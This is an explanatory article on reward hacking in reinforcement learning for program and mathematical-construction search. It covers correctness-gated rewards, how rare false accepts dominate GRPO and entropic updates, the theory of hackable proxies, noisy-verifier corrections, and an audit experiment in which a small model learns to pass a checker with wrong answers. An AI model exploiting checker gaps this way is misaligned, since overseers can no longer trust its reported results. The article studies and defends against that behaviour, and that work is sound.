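# Reward hacking and correctness-truncated rewards in reinforcement learning for code and construction search

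## Rewards paid only to candidates that pass a check

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Reward hacking means raising that reward without achieving the result its designers wanted it to measure. This is a practical worry for people who use language models to search for faster programs or for mathematical objects that beat the best known ones. Such a search produces thousands or even millions of attempts, too many for anyone to read, so an automatic test decides which ones count, and an attempt that fails usually earns nothing.

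### The search loop

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a problem about graphs, which are dots (vertices) joined by lines (edges). The task is to find a graph on 50 vertices that has as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. The obvious method starts from a random graph and adds or removes one edge at a time, keeping every change that helps. In the newer method, a language model writes a program that builds a graph. After the program runs, an automatic procedure called a checker decides whether the graph is valid by looking for triangles and four-cycles, and computes its score by counting the edges. The programs that scored best go into the model's next prompt for it to improve on, and the process repeats. "Candidate" means whatever the checker scores, whether a program or the object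 it builds.

A call to a language model takes far more compute than moving one edge, but Georgiev and colleagues say the approach makes sense because many good mathematical objects have short descriptions in code. The Hoffman–Singleton graph, the best graph for the 50-vertex problem, is one example, while many of the mediocre graphs on which edge-by-edge search gets stuck may have no simple program. A valid graph with 175 edges also proves that the maximum is at least 175. Construction search means searching for explicit objects whose existence proves a bound in this way.

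Google DeepMind built two of the best-known systems of this sort. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier one, FunSearch, and applies it to problems in combinatorics and to packing items into bins. The user supplies a scoring function and a starting program, which can be trivial. Each prompt shows a language model two earlier programs in order of score, and the model writes a third. FunSearch discards any program that runs out of time or memory or produces invalid output, and stores the rest in a database. To keep the programs varied, it divides the database into separate "islands". Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving one. A search used on the order of a million samples from the model. The cap set problem is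 to find the largest set of vectors over the integers modulo 3 in which no three sum to zero. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before, in only four of 140 runs.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presented the successor to FunSearch. FunSearch evolved a single short function, whereas AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of model samples. For a graph problem, its scoring function runs the evolved code, checks that the graph has the required property and returns the graph's size. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that only correct programs near the top of the ranking return to the database. Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat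 it on about 20%.

Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly in what they call search mode, where the evolved program is itself a search procedure. The program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. Search mode is attractive because one slow call to the language model can yield a program that searches millions of objects with little compute. This also gives the search far more chances to exploit a weakness in the scoring rule than if the model wrote out each object itself.

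### Frozen models and trained models

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep the language model frozen, meaning that its weights (the numbers that determine what it writes) do not change during the search. Everything the search learns is stored in the database and the prompts. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) follows the AlphaEvolve pattern to search for matrices with many ones and no forbidden submatrix, and contrasts that pattern with methods that adapt the weights to the problem.

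One such method is TTT-Discover, from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026). It applies reinforcement learning to the same problem it is trying to solve. At each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 candidates in eight groups of 64, and the candidates in each group share a prompt and a starting solution. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make candidates like the better ones more likely. The starting solutions come from a store of earlier attempts, much as in evolutionary search. A run with the open model gpt-oss-120b costs around $500.

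Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared results with and without training on one task, a competition to write the fastest code for an operation on a graphics processor. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds. Independent sampling, with neither training nor reuse of earlier solutions, reached 5,352. Reuse with a frozen model reached 2,061, and reuse with training reached 1,203. Training without reuse reached 5,274, hardly better than independent sampling. On this task, most of the speedup came from reusing earlier solutions, and training helped much more when combined with reuse.

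In a frozen system, deleting a faulty program and its descendants from the database removes the program's influence. Deletion is not enough if the program earned a high reward during training, because the resulting change to the weights remains and affects everything the model writes afterwards.

A widely used training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It comes from the DeepSeekMath project, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) records. The model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, the checker gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and each answer receives an "advantage":

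Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + δ)

The small number δ prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how good an answer ought to be. This method instead compares each answer with the others in its group, so the signal depends on how much the group's rewards vary, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If only one answer in a group of 64 passes, its advantage is about 7.9 and each of the others gets about −0.13, so training strongly reinforces a rare success.

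### The reward

Searches for better programs and constructions need more than 1 or 0, because they are after the best of the valid candidates. The usual reward for a candidate x is

R(x) = V(x) · s(x)

where V(x) is 1 if x passes the validity check and 0 if it fails, and s(x) is a positive score for quality. "Correctness-truncated reward" is a descriptive name for this product. It is not an established term: papers speak of validity checks, of feasibility gates or simply of zero reward for failure. FunSearch's habit of discarding incorrect programs comes to much the same thing, since a discarded program can never serve as a model for the next one. Some designs also cap s from above, so that an implausibly good score earns no more than a merely good one.

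TTT-Discover gives two clear examples. The first is the competition task above, whose candidates are GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Each kernel performs TriMul, a triangular matrix multiplication that is a core part of the protein-structure system AlphaFold. The checker runs each kernel on a fixed set of input shapes. If the kernel fails the correctness checks or times out, the reward is zero. Otherwise the reward is inversely proportional to the geometric mean of the runtimes, so a kernel that is twice as fast on every shape gets twice the reward.

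The second instance is an inequality from additive combinatorics. Take a function f that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Its autoconvolution f∗f measures how strongly f overlaps with a reversed and shifted copy of itself. Mathematicians want the largest constant C₁ for which the peak of f∗f is always at least C₁ times the square of the integral of f. Nobody knows its exact value, but any single valid f proves an upper bound:

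C₁ ≤ max(f∗f) / (∫f)²

The flat function with value 1 on the whole interval has integral 1/2 and a peak overlap of 1/2, so C₁ is at most 2. The candidates in TTT-Discover are step functions, which are constant on each of many small pieces. The reward is proportional to one divided by the bound, or zero if the candidate breaks a rule about its support, sign or integral. The best candidate had 30,000 pieces and lowered the bound from 1.50314 to 1.50286.

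The check V has to come before the score s because s is meaningful only for candidates that pass. For example, V requires f to be nonnegative. If f could be negative, its positive and negative parts could cancel in the overlap and lower the ratio, but the lower ratio would not establish anything about C₁.

The step-function checker is stronger than the kernel checker. It is a closed-form checker, which computes the score from the candidate by a fixed formula. For a step function with pieces of equal width, f∗f is linear between evenly spaced points, so its peak must lie at one of those points. Davide Torlo, a mathematician who reviewed the result for Yuksekgonul and colleagues, describes the verification as straightforward because it only requires evaluating f∗f at those points and checking the constraints. The check is complete apart from rounding and any numerical tolerance the checker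 allows. The kernel checker has no such formula and tests only some inputs, so it can pass a kernel that is wrong on others.

### How the reward can fail

V itself can be wrong in two ways. A false accept is a candidate that passes although it does not meet the intended requirement. This can happen whenever the checker tests only a sample of the cases that the requirement covers. Georgiev and colleagues encountered it when they replaced a condition such as positivity everywhere with a test at finitely many points; they call such a verifier "leaky". A single false accept can have a large effect on training, because GRPO strongly reinforces a lone passing candidate among 64 even if it should have failed. The opposite error, a false reject, fails a candidate that does meet the requirement, which loses a good candidate without reinforcing a bad one.

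Novikov and colleagues dealt with false accepts in two ways when they used AlphaEvolve to speed up Google's own code. For one part of a model's attention computation, they compared every proposed change with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. For a matrix-multiplication kernel, they let AlphaEvolve change only how the kernel divides a large multiplication into tiles, so no candidate could give a mathematically different result. This restriction leaves V much less to check, but it also rules out every improvement outside the tiling.

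A sound validity check does not protect against a wrong score s, and a stricter test of the same validity conditions would not have helped in the following cases. The winning TriMul kernels store intermediate values in a 16-bit number format. The competition's organisers judged that this was within the rules and the stated tolerances, but warned that it could cause numerical instability in full workloads, so the kernels might be unsuitable for a real system even though they are valid and fast. On its biological task, TTT-Discover improved a method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, raising the benchmark score on one dataset from 0.64 to 0.71. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the result, cautioned that better metrics in this field may not lead to better biological insight. In mathematics, Georgiev and colleagues report that the optimiser sometimes drifts towards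 stable, trivial solutions that satisfy the problem as posed but are of no interest.

The reward can also score every candidate correctly and still give the search no direction. In the 50-vertex problem, a graph with many edges and a single triangle earns zero, and so does a program that crashes on its first line. The checker correctly rejects both, but the graph may be one edge away from a record. Under GRPO, if a whole group fails, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. A mixed group has a milder problem. If two kernels fail and two pass with runtimes of 2,000 and 1,900 microseconds, the advantages are about −1.00, −1.00, 0.95 and 1.05. The gap between failing and passing is nearly twenty times the gap between the two working kernels, although saving the last 100 microseconds may have taken the real insight. Yuksekgonul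 and colleagues raise the same objection to training on average reward, and use an "entropic" objective that gives extra weight to the highest rewards.

People who build these systems know this problem well. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best with a rich score that measures improvement, and they exclude theorem proving from its scope because it lacks such a score. TTT-Discover, in its published form, handles only problems with continuous rewards. When Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the natural score was the number of scalar multiplications, a whole number that seldom changes. They added the fraction of random starts that reached the best number, so the score could improve even when that number stayed the same. For a problem about cylinders that must touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues used a continuous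 score based on distances, which led to a faster and more successful search than counting the touching cylinders and giving illegal arrangements a score of minus infinity.

A more general remedy is to replace the hard gate with a soft one. A hard gate, like V above, gives no quality score to a candidate with any violation. A soft gate subtracts a penalty that grows with the violations. In the graph problem, the score could be the number of edges minus a penalty for each triangle and four-cycle. A nearly valid candidate then scores higher than one that crashes. But if the penalty is too small, adding forbidden triangles can raise the score, and an invalid graph can outscore the best valid one.

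A search that stalls for lack of direction is not hacking its reward, and a wrong program that passes the checker may just have an ordinary bug. Language models write such bugs all the time, and most of them lower the reward, because the program crashes or gives a wrong answer that the checker catches. A useful test is whether repairing the program would lower its score. Suppose a kernel mishandles a rare input shape that the checker never tries. If the repaired kernel is about as fast as before, the fault was an ordinary bug. If the kernel was fast because it skipped work that the untested shape needed, the repair slows it down, and the high score came from the gap in the check.

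The model need not intend any of this. The shortcut may first appear as an accidental bug, but the loop selects for high scores, so a bug that raises the score goes into the next prompts or into the weights.

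## Theory of optimising against an imperfect check

Whether a search that raises the measured reward also improves the result its designers want depends on how the two are related. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of how the two can come apart. They compare a proxy reward, which the system receives, with a true reward, which its designers care about. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses what to do. For a language model, it is the probability of each text the model might write. Let J(π) be the average reward that policy π earns. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

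J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the measured reward and lowers the real one. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom never ranks a worse outcome above a better one, so the pair of proxy and true reward is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the bedroom and kitchen, so the pair is hackable.

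Few proxies are unhackable once policies can act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same value or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The argument is short if a policy may toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two plans. Take an unhackable pair in which neither reward gives every policy the same value, and mix a policy that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both. Under each reward, changing the coin's odds can give the mixture any value between the worst and the best. Any other policy π therefore ties with some mixture under the proxy and with some mixture under the true reward. If the two mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would score above π on one reward and below it on the other, which an unhackable pair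 does not allow. The two mixtures are therefore the same for every π, so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

This makes hackability a very broad condition. Suppose three programs have true values of 0, 1 and 3, and a capped reward pays 0, 1 and 1.1. The reward puts the programs in the right order. But a model that writes the worst and the best with equal probability has a true average of 1.5 and a measured average of 0.55, while a model that always writes the middle one averages 1 on both. The measured reward therefore ranks the second model higher, even though the first has the higher true average and the checker has made no false accepts. The result is milder for a finite set of policies, where some unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A search that keeps only its best candidate is in this easier position, unlike a system that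 trains a model on average reward, because the search compares candidates one by one and needs only their order to be right.

The definition also treats wrongly rejecting the best program the same as wrongly accepting a broken one, because both create a reversed pair. Skalse and colleagues concede that this may make their definition too strict. Behaviour that earns a low proxy reward and a high true one is seldom a danger, because optimisation is unlikely to find it. A robot learning to wash dishes, for example, will not solve climate change on the way. Skalse and colleagues also stress that an unhackable pair of reward functions guarantees safety, but that hacking is not certain when the pair is hackable. Its likelihood depends on which policies the optimisation visits, which the definition does not take into account.

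### How a rare false accept wins a search

For the simplest kind of search, which draws independent samples and keeps the best, the probability is easy to work out. Suppose that each sample has a small chance ε of being a false accept, and that every false accept outscores every honest result. The search then returns a false accept whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

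for n samples. TTT-Discover's 50 steps of 512 candidates make n = 25,600. The error rates here are invented. With one false accept per 100,000 samples, a false accept wins about 23% of searches. With one per 10,000, it wins about 92%. At the lower rate but with a million samples, roughly what a FunSearch run used, a false accept is almost certain to win.

An ordinary audit would probably miss an error this rare. At one false accept per 100,000 samples, a random batch of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of containing one. A checker can therefore look almost perfect on typical candidates while the search still returns a wrong answer, because the search reports only the highest-scoring candidate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, cites a similar theoretical result. The accuracy that sampling can reach with an imperfect checker depends on how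 many correct answers the checker still passes when it is strict enough to pass almost no wrong ones. Measurements made with little compute cannot predict that accuracy.

The stronger assumption is that false accepts always score highest. A checker that misses a rounding error may pass a wrong program that is no faster than the correct ones. The assumption is more realistic when the error produces the high score, as when a kernel is fast because it skips necessary work. The other assumption, that samples are independent, fails in any system that learns from its own candidates, because the first false accept changes the chance of a second.

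### One false accept in a training group

How much it changes that chance depends on the training objective. For a given starting solution, TTT-Discover's entropic objective is

J_β = log E[exp(β · R)]

where E is the average over candidates that the model writes, R is the reward, and β is a positive number that sets how much extra weight high rewards get. When β is close to zero, J_β/β is close to the average reward. As β grows, J_β/β approaches the highest reward the model can reach. The gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, is

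∇J_β = E[w(x) · ∇ log π(x)], with w(x) = exp(β · R(x)) / E[exp(β · R)]

The gradient ∇ log π(x) points in the direction that makes candidate x more likely, and w(x) is the weight on that direction. Since w averages 1, w(x) − 1 is the candidate's advantage, as in GRPO.

A single fixed β did not work well. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a large β made training unstable early on, while a small one left almost no signal later, when improvements became tiny. So they set β separately for each group. In a group of N candidates, let qₙ be candidate n's share of the total weight. The following sum, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the shares are from equal:

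Σ qₙ · log(N · qₙ)

The KL divergence of the candidates' weights from uniform is zero when all N candidates have equal weight and ln N when one candidate has all the weight. TTT-Discover raises β, which controls how strongly the weights favour high-reward candidates, until the divergence reaches ln 2, the value it would have if half the group shared all the weight equally. This limit is meant to keep a few outliers from dominating an update.

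Now take a group of 64 in which 63 honest results have the same score and one false accept has a higher one. If q is the false accept's share, the condition becomes

q · ln(64q) + (1 − q) · ln(64(1 − q)/63) = ln 2

and the solution is q ≈ 0.31. The false accept takes about 31% of the weight, twenty times an equal share, and each honest result is left with about 1.1%. TTT-Discover computes each candidate's baseline from the other members of its group, which turns these shares into an advantage of about 28 for the false accept and −0.3 for each honest result. Under GRPO the standardised advantages are about 7.9 and −0.13, the same as for a lone pass among 63 failures. The two methods scale their updates differently, so 28 against 7.9 does not mean that one pushes three and a half times as hard. Within each method, though, the false accept is the only candidate that training makes more likely.

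The size of a false accept's lead over the other samples does not affect how strongly it is reinforced. If one false accept in a group of 64 scores D higher than the other 63, which all tie, then in GRPO its distance from the group's mean is 63D/64 and the standard deviation is D√63/64, so D cancels and the advantage is √63. In the entropic objective, the weights depend only on the product βD. The ln 2 rule always sets β so that this product is about 3.4, so doubling D halves β. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note more generally that adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged.

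If the other 63 kernels in a group tie, one that seems ten times faster because it skips its work gets the same push as one that seems 1% faster because of a lucky timing. Capping implausible scores therefore does not weaken the push unless the cap lowers the false accept's score to match the honest ones. In a real group the honest scores vary, so a larger false score does gain more weight, but no single member of a group of 64 can exceed 31% and 7.9.

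The false accept also affects where later attempts begin. TTT-Discover ranks each stored solution by the best reward among its direct offspring, or by its own reward if it has not yet been used as a starting point, and adds a bonus for high-ranking solutions that the search has seldom used. A false accept with the top reward therefore leads in both ranking and bonus. After its first use, the best reward among its offspring replaces its own, so it keeps its lead only if the model tends to copy the fault. The search keeps the two best offspring of each starting solution. It also bars the ancestors and descendants of a chosen solution from the same step, which slows the spread of a fault, although two offspring of one parent can still start separate groups of attempts.

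### Why a perfect check can still mislead

Suppose now that the checker makes no mistakes at all. With a reward that is zero for every failure, the average reward splits into two factors:

average reward = probability of passing × average score of the candidates that pass

In another example with invented figures, a cautious rewrite of a kernel passes 90% of the time and makes the program 1.1 times as fast, while an ambitious one passes 20% of the time and makes it three times as fast. If the score is the speedup, with zero for a failure, the cautious strategy averages 0.99 and the ambitious one 0.6, so training on average reward shifts the model towards the cautious strategy. The ambitious strategy would have to pass 33% of the time to match that average. But ten ambitious attempts produce at least one threefold speedup in 89% of cases, and cautious attempts never produce more than a 1.1-fold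 speedup, so the ambitious strategy is better for a search that needs one excellent kernel.

The entropic objective can reverse the order, and in this example it gives the ambitious strategy the higher value once β exceeds about 0.46. In a group split evenly between the two strategies, with passes in the expected proportions, TTT-Discover's rule would set β to about 1.05. But the objective favours the ambitious kernels only because they are rare and score highly, and a false accept is also rare and scores highly. Any objective that depends only on rewards treats the two alike, so weighting the best results more heavily pushes the search towards ambitious strategies but also makes it more dependent on the checker.

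In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) argue more strongly against averages. They say that training on expected reward favours familiar changes with predictable outcomes, so the average keeps rising while the best result stalls. They measured the variety of algorithms among correct candidates on four problems (three inequalities and a circle packing). With TTT-Discover, variety fell to 0.65 bits by the fifth round of training. With their own method, which trains five small sets of weights and rewards text on which the five disagree, it averaged about 1.42 bits, and the best result improved on three of the four problems. The runs were small, with six rounds of 64 candidates. The TTT-Discover baseline already used the entropic objective, so averaging cannot be the whole reason it lost variety. Riaz and colleagues note that β may contribute, because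 it rises as the rewards in a group become more equal. Once the model has settled on one kind of solution, very small differences in score then decide what it learns.

The entropic objective, like GRPO, gives no training signal when a whole group fails. If each candidate has a 1% chance of passing, all 16 candidates in a group fail with probability 0.99¹⁶, or 85%. Larger groups help, but 53% of groups of 64 would still have no success. Gupta and Joshi report that groups with identical rewards are common even with a correct checker, and that DAPO, a widely used training method, filters them out of the update. Filtering doesn't create any signal, and the later experiments on partial credit test ways to create some.

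Rare false accepts are also more dangerous on harder problems, where most groups are empty, because they make up a larger share of the training signal. Suppose honest successes and false accepts each occur once per 1,000 candidates. About 97% of groups of 16 are then empty, and half of the groups with a single pass contain a false accept. With the same checker on an easier problem, where one candidate in ten succeeds honestly, false accepts make up only 1% of all passes.

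### False accepts and false rejects as noise

A good deal of theory treats checker errors as random noise on a pass-or-fail reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use two numbers: ρ₀, the chance that a wrong answer passes, and ρ₁, the chance that a correct answer fails. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ₁ on average and a wrong one earns ρ₀. The difference between them is

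J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so its update depends on this difference. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. Gupta and Joshi describe a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues, which predicts that the model learns more slowly when J is positive but below 1, drifts when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. Rad and colleagues' coding experiments matched these predictions.

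In a hard search, false accepts do more damage than false rejects at the same rate, although J weights them equally. Suppose that 1% of candidates are correct. If the checker fails 10% of the correct candidates and makes no other error, every candidate it passes is correct, and the search needs about 11% more samples to find the same number. If its only error is to pass 10% of the wrong candidates, J is still 0.9, but 91% of the candidates that pass are wrong. Training results show a smaller difference. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, as Gupta and Joshi report them, a model trained with J at 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 with a correct checker.

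False rejects do more harm when they follow a pattern. If a checker fails every program that uses an unfamiliar but valid method, drawing more samples won't help, and the model learns to avoid that method. In one case in the survey, a checker rejected answers in English and the model learned to answer in Chinese. The change of language didn't harm the mathematics, but a search could lose its best method in the same way.

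If the two error rates are known, the reward can be corrected. Cai and colleagues' "backward" correction replaces the observed reward R̃, which is 1 or 0, with

(R̃ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, a pass counts as 1.29 and a failure as −0.14. A correct answer passes 80% of the time and earns 1 on average, while a wrong answer passes 10% of the time and earns 0 on average. The correction removes the bias, but dividing by a small J magnifies the random variation. The "forward" correction needs only ρ₁. It multiplies the push towards each accepted answer by ρ₁ and towards each rejected answer by ρ₁ − 1. On average, the pushes on correct answers then cancel and wrong answers become less likely, so the average update has the same direction as it would with a perfect checker. To estimate ρ₁ during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample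 of the rejected answers.

The backward correction has no effect if it is applied before GRPO's standardisation. The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and standardisation removes both changes, just as it removes the size of a false score. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the standardisation and use the corrected rewards in the update.

Both corrections assume that an error depends only on whether the answer is correct and not on what it contains. A test suite with a gap violates this assumption, because a kernel that mishandles an untested shape passes every time, and a model can learn to write such kernels. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies they survey that whether errors depend on an answer's content matters more than how often they occur. In one study they cite, a model trained with the rewards on 40% of questions flipped at random still improved from about 5%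 to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% without the errors. In another, a checker that wrongly passed answers containing a particular word drove accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The damage varied with the product of how much the word raised the reward and how often the model used it at the start. Random errors can also be harmful, since a different model collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were flipped. According to the survey, neither of Cai and colleagues' corrections had been tried against errors that a model can learn to trigger, and the lack of a theory for such errors is the largest gap in the field.

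### What the checker's own feedback cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) provides part of a theory of optimising against an imperfect check. RLVR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training on automatic checks. The paper's checker gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and it never rejects a correct answer, so every error is a false accept. The paper models training as a smooth movement along the exact gradient of the pass rate, without sampling noise.

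Let p be the share of answers that pass the check and q the share of passing answers that are wrong. The share of answers that are correct is p(1 − q). Training raises p, but the share of correct answers falls if q rises fast enough. If p goes from 50% to 80% while q goes from 20% to 55%, the average reward rises by 30 points and the share of correct answers drops from 40% to 36%.

When does q rise? In the simplest case there is one prompt with three possible answers, one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected, and the model adjusts a separate number for each. Then the false accept gains on the correct answer exactly when it is already the more common of the two. In a larger model, answers share weights and the condition is more complicated. Let g_C, g_F and g_N be the average directions in weight space that make correct answers, false accepts and rejected answers more likely.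 The share q grows when

(g_F − g_C) · (g_C − g_N) + q · ‖g_F − g_C‖² > 0

The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive when the change that separates correct answers from rejected ones also favours false accepts over correct answers. For instance, if passing programs tend to be shorter than failing ones, and false accepts are shorter still, learning to write short programs helps false accepts most. Leakage can also be negative and hold false accepts back. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so false accepts can promote their own growth.

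In a small simulation with an initial pass rate of two thirds, the starting value of q determined how training went. When q started at 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 50%, correctness fell from the beginning. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell while reward kept rising, so measuring true performance early in training would have given false reassurance.

These results probably understate the problem for program search. A pass-or-fail reward is the same for a correct answer and a false accept. If passing answers are also scored for quality, and some false accept scores higher than every correct answer, a model that maximises average reward will write only false accepts.

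Moya and colleagues then argue that an observer could not detect the problem from the training record, even with access to every prompt, answer, checker verdict, weight and gradient. Their argument compares two worlds with the same checker, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. Both runs start from the same weights and use the same random choices, so the model writes the same first answer in each. The checker gives the same verdict, so the update and the next answer are also the same. By induction, the two records are identical. An alarm based on the record must therefore go off in both worlds, which is a false alarm in the first, or in neither, which is a miss in the second.

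Knowing that false accepts exist does not help to find them. Suppose the checker accepts the same answers in two worlds, but the correct answers in each world are the false accepts in the other. A method that uses only the model and the checker's verdicts makes the same adjustment in both worlds, so if it reduces false accepts in one, it reduces correct answers in the other. No such method is guaranteed to reduce false accepts without losing correct answers. This includes common safeguards such as penalties on large changes to the model.

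The proofs rule out a guarantee that holds whatever the correct answers are, but they allow for monitors that use knowledge about the task. For example, a kernel that appears to run faster than its hardware can move the data must be wrong, and anyone who knows the hardware can tell without another test. The closed-form checker for step functions tests the requirement itself, so it leaves hardly any alternative worlds. But if a test suite covers only some inputs, running it more often adds no information about the others.

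### An experiment with audits

Moya and colleagues tested these ideas on a task where they could compute every correct answer. Each prompt gives six digits, each 1 or 2, and a table that lists a pair of digits for each. The correct answer replaces each of the six digits with its pair, giving twelve digits. The checker compares only the last pair. Each prompt also contains a hint, a twelve-digit string whose last pair is right but whose first ten digits contain at least one error, so a model that copies the hint passes with a wrong answer.

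They first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the checker rejects. Then they trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight answers per prompt, and repeated this training with five random seeds. On held-out prompts, the average pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The pass rate rose and the share of correct answers fell in all five runs. Training from a second starting mixture, with fewer rejected answers, ended with 0.5% correct answers.

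The setup made this outcome likely. The hint put the shortcut in every prompt, the fine-tuning taught the model to use it, and false accepts already outnumbered correct answers, 39.1% to 30.5%, before reinforcement learning began. The experiment shows how fast the mechanism can work, since each run used only 320 answers, but it did not measure how often a model would discover such a shortcut unaided.

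Moya and colleagues' remedy, projected audit correction, audits each accepted answer with a fixed probability after each batch to find out whether it is really correct. From the false accepts it finds, the method estimates the direction in weight space that makes false accepts more likely. It weights each false accept found by the inverse of the audit probability, so at a probability of one quarter, each counts four times. It then removes the part of this direction that would change the overall pass rate and subtracts the rest from the GRPO update. To a first approximation, the pass rate still grows as before, so any probability that false accepts lose goes to correct answers. Moya and colleagues also tried a plain version that skips the removal step.

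| Method | Share of accepted answers audited | Correct answers (mean ± standard deviation over five seeds) | False accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | none | 2.2% ± 2.4 | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | all | 97.2% ± 2.0 | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | half | 93.9% ± 4.6 | 5.2% |
| Projected correction | a quarter | 95.2% ± 2.1 | 4.4% |
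| Plain correction | all | 98.4% ± 2.6 | 1.2% |
| Plain correction | half | 97.2% ± 2.0 | 1.9% |
| Plain correction | a quarter | 96.1% ± 1.1 | 3.4% |

The audits clearly matter more than the projection. At every audit rate, the plain version finished with slightly more correct answers, although most of the differences are within the variation between seeds. The projection did help the model learn sooner. With full auditing, 85.0% of answers were correct after five rounds with the projection, against 65.6% for the plain version, both measured on a small separate set of prompts.

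Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run of 320 answers, compared with about 293 for full auditing. At the same rate, a TTT-Discover run would need 5,760 audits, which is far too many for human experts, though perhaps not for a slower and stricter program. The audits in this experiment were always right, and Moya and colleagues warn that mistaken audits could weaken the correction.

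Random audits suit an error that appears in a large share of accepted answers, as it did here. They would do little against the one-in-100,000 false accept in the selection example, since auditing a random quarter of accepted answers would miss it three times out of four. Auditing the highest-scoring candidates would make more sense. A TTT-Discover run has 400 groups, so checking the top candidate in each would take 400 audits and would cover the candidates that training rewards most. Moya and colleagues' argument for partial audits does not apply to this scheme, because the argument requires every accepted answer to have some chance of being audited.

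## Case reports from the search for mathematical constructions

When a checker tests only a sample of the conditions or an approximation to them, a record score may prove nothing.

### A checker that tests the whole requirement

The autocorrelation inequality described earlier shows what a complete check involves. A candidate is a list of heights a₁ to aₙ, one for each of n equal pieces of the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Because f∗f is linear between evenly spaced points, its peak depends only on the sums

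c_m = sum of aᵢ · aⱼ over all pairs with i + j = m

where m runs from 2 to 2n. The candidate then proves that

C₁ ≤ 2n · max(c_m) / (a₁ + … + aₙ)²

The formula gives 2 for a single piece, the bound from the flat function. Two pieces with heights 1 and 1/2 do better. Their sums are 1, 1 and 1/4, so the bound is 4 · 1 / 1.5², or about 1.778. No other pair of heights beats this, and only rescaled or reversed versions of the same pair match it.

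The best two-piece function has two sums tied for the largest, so lowering only one of them would not reduce the maximum. Functions with many pieces behave similarly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that TTT-Discover made its last gains by optimising only at the positions where f∗f was close to its peak.

Their record function has 30,000 pieces and therefore 59,999 sums. Rounding error is too small to affect the result, because adding 30,000 nonnegative products in double-precision arithmetic causes a relative error of at most about three parts in a trillion, while the new bound improves on the previous one by about one part in 5,000. The paper gives the bound as 1.50286 in its text and 1.50287 in its results table. The safer figure is 1.50287, because an upper bound must be rounded up to stay proved.

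The check on the signs of the heights matters far more than rounding. Georgiev and colleagues also studied the version of the problem in which f may be negative, and AlphaEvolve reached a ratio of 1.4557. A checker that did not test the signs would therefore report 1.4557 for the original problem, which would look like an advance about 170 times as large as the real one. This false result would not contradict any known bound, because mathematicians have proved only that C₁ is at least 1.28.

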